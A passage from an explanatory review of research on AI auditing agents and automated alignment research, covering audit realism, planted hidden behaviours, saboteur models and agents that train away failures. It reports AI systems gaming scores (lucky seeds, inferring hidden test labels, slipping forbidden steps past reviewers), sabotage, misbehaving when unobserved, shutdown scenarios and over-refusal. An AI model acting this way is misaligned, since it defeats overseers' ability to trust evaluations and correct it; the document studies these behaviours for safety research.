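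Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, looked for a measure that does not depend on what the target says. They showed a judge one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the audit:

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge took the audit for real use / all pairs

One experiment compared 50 audits with 25 transcripts of Kissane's own work in Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. To see whether the target would cheat, each audit gave it a programming task with a test it could not pass and told it not to change the tests. Audits that perfectly imitated the real transcripts would score about 50%.

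The win rate was 4.6% with Petri's usual invented materials and 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. How often Sonnet 4.5 cheated did not change significantly. Its behaviour on these tasks may not depend on whether it suspects a test. Alternatively, the improved audits may still have been too easy to recognise, since a cautious model might misbehave only if it were almost certain that nobody was testing it. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the more realistic audits, but the difference was well within the uncertainty.

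Real materials helped less when the scenario was suspicious. In one such scenario, the target learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. The win rate was near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the scenario alone raised it to 15.0%, and adding real materials raised it only to 19.3%. The judge was also more likely to mistake real conversations for tests if they contained harmful requests. This limits what any auditor can achieve, because the most dangerous situations are rare and look staged even when they are real.

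### Planted flaws and natural ones

The results so far come mainly from flaws that researchers planted, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. A flaw that develops over the whole of training may leave more diffuse traces. But secrecy training makes planted flaws harder to find, and most real models have had no training specifically designed to conceal a flaw.

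The investigator's record on released models is mixed. Boyer notes that it found cases of harmful content but missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail.

Some newer methods rely less on asking the right question. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tuned many copies of a model to have different known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes all of them describe what they had learned. The add-on also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways, and it achieved the best result to date on an existing auditing benchmark. It reports behaviours learned in fine-tuning, so these results do not show that it would find a flaw from the original training.

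*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) tested a method on five planted behaviours, then on natural ones. Each of five models misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers, and each had a partner that did not misbehave even then. Ten prompting attacks, including prefills, drew the bad behaviour from both kinds of model at indistinguishable rates.

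The new method instead trains the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, while allowing only a small random fraction p of its trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should need less change to show it openly. The researchers compare the result with unrestricted training:

recovered share = behaviour score after training a fraction p / score after training all parameters

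They applied this to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour, and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. The choice of p matters because the model learns nothing with too few parameters and learns any behaviour easily with too many.

The auditor must already suspect the behaviour but does not have to know what triggers it. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. Their test on Qwen also shows why natural flaws make poor benchmarks. They treated the outbursts and the drug advice as absent because a large search by other researchers had found no prompts that produced them, but such a search can miss things too.

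An agent may also fail to find a planted flaw because the model shows it too faintly. Kane and colleagues also tried their method on seven AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. They chose these models by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with the original Qwen, using criteria they had fixed in advance. Faint behaviour is less of a concern for the main AuditBench results, because all 56 Llama models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

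### Audits before a release

AI developers already use these agents on models they are about to release. The red-teaming agent contributed to the audit of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and Anthropic has included Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research, and researchers use its scores to compare training methods. Later in 2026, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that its results would not depend on a company that sells models. An add-on called Dish now runs audits with a model's real system prompt and scaffold.

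Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (January 2026). They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model. Bowman, who plays a similar role in the real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

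He identified all five correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97%, and the chance for each harmless model below 50%. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, and the summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged it. The evidence then disappeared when the system combined thousands of transcripts. To take an invented example, if ten of 2,100 transcripts scored 10 for sabotage instead of 1, the average would rise by only

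10 × 9 / 2,100 ≈ 0.04.

Bowman found the missing evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

The two harmless models showed more generic misbehaviour than the released Sonnet 4.5, which hid the sabotage in the averages and made the agent's task harder than usual. All three saboteurs would have stood out against the released model without human help. The test was easy in other respects, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour. They also sometimes sabotaged ordinary coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues did not test saboteurs that make only subtle mistakes, or that behave well when they recognise an audit.

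## Agents that search for ways to train a strong model from a weak one

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues asked agents to find out how best to train a capable model when its only teacher is a less capable one. The agents could have every idea scored, and within five days they had much better results than two researchers who had worked on the same problem for a week.

### Weak teachers and strong students

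Developers steer language models largely with human ratings, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when raters can't, for example because a model has written a million lines of complicated code. To study this with existing models, they had a small language model stand in for the human and a much larger one for the superhuman AI.

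The procedure is simple. Researchers first fine-tune the small model, the weak teacher, on correct answers to a task. The teacher then labels new examples, making many mistakes, and the researchers fine-tune the large model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tune a copy of the large model on correct answers, and this copy's accuracy is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is

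PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A PGR of 0.23 then means the student is right 60 + 0.23 × 20 = 64.6% of the time, and a PGR of 0.97 means 79.4%. A student that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

The student could learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues hoped it would instead outperform the teacher, because a large model has often already learned the relevant concepts. If so, the teacher only has to bring out that knowledge. When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, plain fine-tuning typically recovered about half of the performance gap on standard language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also rewarded confident predictions. Fine-tuning did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer.

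The small model is an imperfect stand-in for a person. Burns and colleagues point out that a future AI will probably model human judgment in detail, so it may imitate human errors more easily than today's models imitate a small model's errors. Today's models have also been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well. No such text exists for superhuman knowledge, so that knowledge might be harder to draw out. A method with a high PGR could therefore still fail on the problem it is meant for.

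Another reason for choosing this problem, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), is that a weak-to-strong method that worked across many subjects could help train agents to judge fuzzier research tasks, such as scoping a project, that nobody can score reliably.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

Wen and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many parameters, as the student. Both models are small enough to fine-tune in less than two hours. The main task was choosing the better of two chatbot replies, which had gone badly in 2023. The team kept two other tasks for later, judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct and judging whether a piece of code is correct. Each task had one test set similar to the training data and another that was harder or came from a different source. For chat, the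 training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the second test set came from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

The nine agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with ready-made functions for training models and code for methods people had already tried. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and stored copies of their code where the others could download them. None of the sandboxes contained the correct labels. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR. There was no limit on the number of submissions.

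Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods. These included training on all the teacher's labels, training only on the labels the teacher was confident about, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher judge. Their best PGR on chat was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

### How fair the comparison was

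The jump from 0.23 to 0.97 is weak evidence about whether the people or the agents were better researchers. Even at ten hours a day, two people would have worked 140 hours in a week, less than a fifth of the agents' total. The people were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the results of that tuning to start from. The LessWrong post *takes on automating alignment* argues that people might have won if they had run as many experiments, but this is one commentator's untested guess. Even if it is right, the agents still have a practical advantage, because people would need a very long time to run that many experiments by hand.

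Unlimited scoring is a more serious problem, because it affects whether the 0.97 is real. A test set that an agent has consulted hundreds of times is no longer a held-out test, and Wen and colleagues say themselves that theirs had essentially become a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. Some inflation follows from chance alone. In the example above, with a gap of 20 percentage points and a test of 1,000 questions, the sampling error of a student's accuracy is about 1.4 points, or 0.07 on the PGR scale. If 100 equally good methods had independent errors of this size, the best of them would on average appear better than it was by

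2.5 × 0.07 ≈ 0.18.

Judging by these numbers, which are invented, luck could explain part of a lead of 0.74 but hardly most of it. But an agent that adapts its method to the scores can gain more than it would by luck.

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent overfits to the score it is trying to raise. In the experiments, a single agent, usually Claude Opus 4.7, made 300 successive changes to a program that trains or prompts a small model, keeping each change that raised the score. On four tasks, the gains in that score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on other benchmarks of related abilities. Not all of this difference is overfitting, because even a real improvement would be somewhat smaller on a different benchmark.

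Researchers in this field normally check against the correct answers during development. Burns and colleagues did so many times in 2023, but they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. In the 2026 experiment, the mathematics and code tasks served as the held-out test and are better evidence than the chat score.

### The EM posterior method

The agents' methods were mostly understandable, and the researchers spent far less time checking them than they would have spent inventing them. One method, EM posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. It estimates the correct label of every training example from two imperfect sources, the teacher's label and the untrained student's prediction.

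The program shows the student a question with replies A and B and records how much more probability the student assigns to the answer "A" than to the answer "B". It repeats this with three wordings, each with the replies in both orders, since a model may favour whichever reply comes first. The program combines the six readings into a prior π, its estimate of the probability that A is better before it uses the teacher's label.

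The program then estimates how far to trust the teacher on each example:

t(x) = σ(a·x + a₀), the chance that the teacher picks A when A is better

f(x) = σ(b·x + b₀), the chance that the teacher picks A when B is better

Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and x describes the example by four features: the teacher's confidence, the average of the student's readings, how much those readings vary, and whether the two models agree. The program has no correct labels from which to learn a and b. It looks instead for the values that make the labels the teacher actually gave most probable, using

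P(teacher picks A) = π·t + (1 − π)·f

Bayes' rule then combines the two sources. If the teacher picked A,

P(A is better) = π·t / [π·t + (1 − π)·f]

The table works this out for three invented examples in which the teacher picked A.

| | π | t | f | P(A is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student leans towards B, teacher reliable | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| Student leans towards B, teacher unreliable | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
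| Student has no opinion, teacher unreliable | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

In the second example, the method rejects the teacher's label. The student then trains on these probabilities instead of the original labels, after an adjustment that makes confident probabilities more extreme and doubtful ones less so. The student's predictions should be better after training, so the program replaces the old readings with them, estimates the teacher's reliability again and recalculates every label. It does this twice. Alternating between estimating hidden labels and refitting the model that explains them is called expectation–maximisation, the "EM" in the method's name.

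Another method scored 0.93 with a different source of information. A sensible judge should reverse its answer when the two replies change places. After some ordinary training on the teacher's labels, the program makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that make its answers both confident and consistent:

fitness = average of (1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the probability the student gives to the first reply, and p′ is the probability it gives to the first position after the swap. A student with p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.1 scores 0.8. A student that always prefers the first position, with p = p′ = 0.9, scores 0.16. The formula uses no labels, so a student that always chose the longer reply would score very well. Only the earlier training stops the method from rewarding such a rule.

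A much simpler method raises doubts about the scores. It scored 0.68 by training the student on the half of the data about which the teacher is most confident, then on all of the data at half the learning rate. The researchers had tuned their own method that trains on confident labels, but none of their methods scored above 0.23. The second stage may explain the difference, or part of the 0.68 may have come from repeated scoring.

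### What helped the agents

The team ran the experiment with and without assigned research directions. *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026) quotes the team describing these directions as short and very ambiguous, for example combining weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which draws out a model's knowledge without labels. Other agents started from interpretability tools or from reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic, agents without directions still reached almost three times the human score, or somewhat below 0.69.

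To measure how far the undirected agents had crowded together, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (in which the student learns from its own answers), data filtering and ensembles of several models. They then measured how evenly the agents were spread over the families at each moment, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.17 bits. If six work on self-training and three on ensembles, H is 0.92, and if all nine work on self-training it is zero. Without directions the entropy soon collapsed, and with directions it did not. The team ran one group of nine agents in each condition, so chance may have contributed to the difference in their scores.

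More detailed guidance worked less well. In development runs, the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and agents working from this pool made much slower progress. Many of the ideas were again about self-training. Others sounded principled but failed in practice. An agent that had chosen such an idea itself would have dropped it after the first bad results.

Fixed workflows and evolutionary search also held the agents back. In evolutionary search, a program keeps and mutates ideas based only on their scores. If training breaks down because the learning rate is too high, the program receives only a bad score and may discard the whole approach. An agent can read the training log, correct the learning rate and rerun the experiment.

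How agents shared their findings also mattered. When they had to query a database, they searched by keyword and found only what they already knew to look for. They did best when every finding was copied into their own sandbox, where they could browse. Like the result on workflows, these comparisons come only from development runs. In a later experiment by Chen and colleagues, removing the forum lowered the score by about six percentage points, but that was a single run.

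The evidence on variety is less consistent. Chen and colleagues found no link between the breadth of their agents' ideas and their scores, and giving five agents different human-written directions did not help. Experiments by He and colleagues suggest one explanation. Their single agent kept editing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of idea fell by 50–70%. The researchers then made the agent favour kinds of change it had neglected and reject changes too similar to recent ones. They also tested a program that picked changes at random from the agent's first batch of suggestions. The table gives averages over the four tasks, and the last column is the product of the other two.

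| | Gain in the agent's own score (ordinary agent = 1) | Share of the gain that appeared on other benchmarks | Gain on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Agent pushed towards variety | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Random choice of changes | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.39 |

Variety made almost no difference to the score the agent was trying to raise, which fits Chen and colleagues' result, but it increased the gains on other benchmarks by more than half. On those benchmarks, the ordinary agent did little better than random choice, even though it learned from feedback. This doesn't explain why variety raised the main score for Wen's agents. The reason may be that they worked in parallel, since nine agents pursuing the same idea waste more effort than one does.

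Both accounts of the April experiment question how much agents need research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. Wen and colleagues argue that if taste is judged only by results, it is debatable whether agents need it or just need variety. EM posterior, which models the probability that each label is correct, may sound elegant and still perform worse than plain self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs. Anthropic, like Leike, suggests that sheer volume could make up for poor taste.

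That argument depends on a score that is easy to compute and can be trusted to pick out the good ideas. When the score is flawed, testing more ideas also turns up more that exploit the flaw, as the ordinary agent's results in the table indicate. People also supplied some of the taste. They proposed directions, chose the problem, built the datasets and checked for cheating, so Clark's claim that proposing directions was the only meaningful human role is too strong. The researchers expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

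### Cheating, and why new datasets are needed

Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tasks hard to game. On the code task, for example, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that a model could not guess the label from the difficulty alone. The agents nevertheless found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- They used accidental patterns in the data that tended to go with the right label.
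- They trained the same method with many random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, and kept the luckiest result.
- They worked out some of the hidden test labels from the server's scores.
- On the code task, they ran the solutions to see which ones worked, which made both the teacher and the student irrelevant.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely low, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and cheated in the same ways. Anthropic reports that the team detected and disqualified the hacked entries. Lucky seeds are the hardest of these tricks to rule out, because a lucky run of an honest method looks like a better method.

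Later agents behaved similarly. Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs in which four to six Claude agents submitted a couple of hundred results to a leaderboard over about 16 hours. In one run, an agent decided that the hidden test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row to exploit the noise. A commenter on the post had told Claude Fable that its true goal was the score on a test set it would never see, but the model's last 13 submissions were still the same algorithm with different seeds, which could not be expected to help on that test. In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score on the official measure almost at once, so they devised harder measures and used those to improve their methods.

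The usual safeguard against shortcuts is a second test set that differs from the training data. Wen and colleagues had one for each task, but the safeguard failed on mathematics and code, where methods that relied on patterns in the data also scored well on the second set. That set had harder or different questions, but the same team had built it for the same task, and the patterns were still present. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' discoveries on entirely new datasets. They also suggest having agents develop their methods on several datasets at once, so that exploiting a peculiarity of one helps less.

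### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude Sonnet 4

The team applied its own advice to two methods that agents had developed on the chat task. The researchers could adjust settings such as the learning rate, but could not add or remove parts of a method.

| | Chat | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human-tuned method | 0.23 | not given | about half of 0.47 |
| Agents' best method | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
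| Agents' second method | not given | 0.75 | made matters worse |

The result on mathematics is the best evidence that the top method's effect was real, because the agents had not been optimising for that task. On code, the top method lost about half of its effect. The second method relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much weaker at judging code than mathematics. An agent that sees only chat data cannot discover that its method depends on a strength the student lacks on other tasks.

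In the last trial, the team applied one of the agents' methods to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences between chat replies. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's announcement and Clark both call the method in this trial the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method's effect vanished in production. The full write-up by Wen and colleagues identifies the method as EM posterior, whose PGR on chat was 0.78, well below the top score of 0.97. The failure is therefore not evidence about the method that had transferred so well to mathematics.

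EM posterior can correct the teacher only if the untrained student's own predictions are informative enough, and on the production data they were not. As the last row of the earlier table shows, when π is 0.5 the calculation makes the teacher's label less certain but never reverses it, unless the teacher picks A more often when B is better than when A is better. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge, since they only had it answer "A" or "B" in a single token. They did not try letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to each full reply.

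## Agents that train away known alignment failures

The April 2026 agents worked on a stand-in for the future problem of supervising a model more capable than its teacher. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) turned to problems that current models already have, such as lying under pressure. They first titled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and later changed the title to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The narrower claim fits the experiment better because researchers could already measure all of these failures with public benchmarks.

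### One iteration

Each run addresses one failure in one target model. For deception, the target was Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It can name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked directly, but it may name another city if the user offers a tip for an answer they like, or asks it to continue a document in which Sydney is the capital.

Before the main run, four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the web and write a shared survey of published methods, with a short recipe for each. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Their briefing lists the benchmarks and the target's current score on each, but none of the questions.

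In each iteration, an agent reads the survey and the results so far, compares a few candidate methods and describes its choice in a short paper. The system locks this text before training begins, so the agent cannot later adjust its reasoning to fit the result. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies answers from the agent or a larger model. A second monitor checks that the code does what the paper describes. If both approve, the agent trains the target for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scores the trained model, and the result and code go onto a shared leaderboard and forum. The agent then starts a new session with a file of notes on what it has already tried.

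This design closes one loophole that Wen and colleagues found in April, in which agents worked out hidden test labels from the scores on their predictions. Its agents submit a trained model instead of predictions, and they cannot read the test questions, which belong to a different user account.

The winning method for reducing deception first collected the target model's own answers to plain questions, then trained it to give the same answers under pressure. This risked teaching the model to ignore everything around a question, including legitimate requests, such as for a particular format. The agent therefore wrote pairs of passages that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to continue the true version and correct the false one, which it could do only by taking account of whether the statement was true.

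### The score and the ten results

For each benchmark, the scoring program computes how much of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect score the method has closed:

c = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

Each failure has three to five such benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of their results:

overall score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n)

The score is a geometric mean, so a method that closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of three gaps scores the cube root of 0.08, or 0.43, although the ordinary average is 0.5. If any benchmark stays the same or gets worse, the total score is zero. An agent therefore cannot score well by solving only the easiest benchmark.

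The table gives the best result for each failure, with figures from the first release by Chen and colleagues. The last column shows the larger model on which the team later repeated the training.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Target model | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Qwen 4B |
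| Deception | Says what it "knows" to be false when pressured | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Gemma 9B |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Qwen 4B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Olmo 7B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Phi 14B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Phi 14B |
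| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Phi 14B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Llama 8B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Phi 14B |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Qwen 4B |

The agents reached 96% on reward hacking after trying only 44 methods, compared with 151 to 221 for each of the other failures. The percentages do not rank the failures by difficulty, because their models and benchmarks differ. The geometric mean also hides large differences between tests of the same failure. On sycophancy, the best method closed 68% of the gap on a test of whether the model's feedback flatters the user, and 33% on a test about personal conflicts. Its overall score of 26% implies that it closed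 only about 8% on the remaining test.

People did much of the work that made these scores possible. For each candidate benchmark, the team read about 25 questions and 25 model responses to check that the labels were right and the questions elicited the failure. They also matched each failure with a model with substantial room to improve.

### Whether the fixes worked elsewhere

The team kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, and the top method on every leaderboard beat the untrained model on the corresponding hidden benchmark. Some hidden benchmarks were very different from the training benchmarks, such as the one for prompt injection, which gave the model tools to use. Others were similar to the training benchmarks: for power seeking, the team used unseen games from a text-adventure benchmark whose other games the agents had been optimising for, and for privacy, it held back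 the questions on European data protection law from a benchmark that the agents also used.

For each failure, the researchers then picked whichever leading method had the best held-out score and ran its training program on a larger model. The improvement persisted in all ten cases. In four of them the larger model came from a different family, so those methods did not work only because of a quirk of the original model. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, which is still small.

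Agents needed to be scored on several benchmarks. When a team could see only one prompt-injection benchmark, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but it closed only 2.0% on one unseen benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on another. In a larger test on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark, and their winning methods' average change on unseen benchmarks was close to zero. A single benchmark also gave higher scores to models that refused too much. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the methods that the team rejected for over-refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those it accepted.

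The Petri agent audited the models in a test that resembled none of the benchmarks. The trained models behaved better than the untrained ones on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited lower-ranked methods from the leaderboard. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| | Untrained | Near the bottom | 10th percentile | Middle | Winner |
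|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

On this scale, the share of the distance to a perfect audit that each winner covered was

deception: (7.5 − 5.7) / (7.5 − 1) ≈ 28%

prompt injection: (8.7 − 2.1) / (8.7 − 1) ≈ 86%

These methods had achieved 82% and 79% on the benchmarks. The benchmark results were reasonably accurate for prompt injection, but on deception the model remained much less honest than its score suggested. Part of the difference arises because the judge scores each conversation by its worst moment, so a model that usually resists pressure can still do badly.

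For both failures, moving up through the top half of the leaderboard added little safety. The benchmarks may stop being informative at that point, or these small models may already be about as safe as half an hour of training can make them. Chen and colleagues also note that steady returns could look flat on this scale, and with four methods per failure they could not tell which explanation was right. A higher benchmark score therefore did not guarantee a safer model. In another experiment, on sycophancy, the team accepted only ideas that a judge considered surprising. The benchmark score rose from 23% to 34%, but the winning method did worse in the Petri audit than the winner chosen without that restriction.

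### What the training cost the models

Safety training can make a model worse at other things, so three capability tests measured each trained model's general knowledge, school mathematics and ability to follow precise instructions. The scoring program rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on at least one test lay entirely below the untrained model's.

This is a lenient rule. The instruction test has 200 prompts. If a model passes 70% of them, the interval extends

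1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 6.4 percentage points

in each direction, so two such intervals separate only when the scores differ by nearly 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the smallest drop that the rule can catch at roughly 11 to 13 points.

Smaller losses did get through. General knowledge held steady or improved for eight of the ten winners. But instruction-following fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in the case of prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination. The winner for reward hacking also lost 10 points in mathematics. Each of these drops could be noise taken alone, but ten falls out of ten are hard to put down to chance. If training had no effect and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall about once in a thousand times:

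(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

The true probability is somewhat higher because some failures share a target model and therefore a starting score. Even so, the methods probably made the models slightly worse at following instructions. Anthropic announced that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, but the later version of the paper concludes only that they "largely" preserved them.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

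For a human baseline, the team recruited 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team implemented each idea, trained the target with three random seeds and scored the results the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea.

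The size of the agents' lead depends on which figures one compares. In its announcement, Anthropic compares 85% of the deception gap closed by the agents with 20% closed by people. The 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas, including the failures. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method, which closed 82% of the gap, did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would therefore have closed about 68%. Both methods trained the model towards its own unpressured answers, but the human one concentrated on prompts where the model had given in. The agents' lead was larger on other failures. The best human idea closed 10% of the gap on jailbreaks and 12% on sycophancy, while the agents closed 67% and 26%.

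The comparison is unfair mainly because the human researchers could not iterate: they wrote a proposal and never saw a score. This matters especially with a geometric mean, because an idea that helps on two benchmarks and slightly hurts on a third scores zero. An agent that received such a zero could see which benchmark was responsible and fix the method. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, but some of those ideas may have needed only one correction to get a good result.

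The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck biases it upwards, as with the best scores in April. If 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about 3 percentage points (one standard deviation), the best of them would on average appear better than it was by

2.65 × 3 ≈ 8 percentage points.

The 3-point figure is a made-up example, and the bias would be smaller if a few methods were clearly better than the rest. A bias of this size could explain a good part of the 14-point lead on deception, but very little of the 57-point lead on jailbreaks. The held-out results do not have this bias, because the agents could not select methods by their held-out scores.

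Chen and colleagues read the contest as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them. They do not treat it as a direct comparison either. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, but that figure includes failures on which they only had to beat a score of zero. On the four failures with a valid human score above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours, or about 43 agent-hours across five agents, compared with at most eight hours for the person.

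### Where the agents' ideas came from

Agents that started from a human idea did no better than those without one. They had to implement the idea faithfully before changing it, but could abandon it after a fair trial. For jailbreaks, the researchers compared seven unguided teams with seven whose agents shared one human idea and seven whose five agents each received a different one. The teams with five ideas began with more varied methods, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and all three kinds of team ended up concentrating on one approach.

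Chen and colleagues caution that this does not show that human ideas are useless, because the agents began every run by reading the same human-written literature. The agents relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the target on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to make a good answer more likely relative to a bad one. Claude models rated how surprising the ideas were on a scale of 1 to 100, and human ideas averaged 42 while typical agent ideas averaged 33. For well-studied failures, published work may have supplied most of the research judgment the agents needed.

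The agents did add something to the recipes they found. To see what, the team restricted what they could do on sycophancy:

| What the agents could use | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any method | 26.4% |

In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers word by word. Training it to match a frozen copy gives it more information, because it learns the probability the copy assigns to every possible next word. The unrestricted winner first shifted the copy's internal activity away from a direction associated with sycophancy, then trained the model to match the altered copy. Letting agents build better data achieved little here unless they could also change the training method. The comparison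 covers one failure in one small model, with a single run per row.

The survey may also have helped. Without internet access, agents with a survey closed 29.4% of the gap and agents without one closed 20.7%. The full system, which had both the survey and internet access, closed 23.3% after the same number of methods. Its lower score than the survey-only agents is probably due to chance rather than to internet access, and Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of one condition varied by more than these differences.

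### How often the agents cheated

After the runs, monitors searched the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. Most of the others involved training data that imitated a benchmark, or an attempt to get a forbidden step past the reviewer. One of the reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the methods the team reported as winners involved cheating.

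The 2.4% includes only cases the monitors recognised, and the model that confirmed each case, Claude Opus 4.8, also ran the agents. These cases were fairly easy to detect because the agents often stated their intentions in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that a model that optimised harder for its score could tamper with the evaluation or hide what it was doing.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

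In the main study, a strong model worked on much weaker ones, one failure at a time. A developer would need to fix many failures at once, and a cure for one can aggravate another. Chen and colleagues therefore gave agents ten kinds of harm to reduce together in two larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, with Petri audits in place of benchmarks. An ordinary geometric mean would have been zero whenever one of the ten failed to improve, so they changed the formula:

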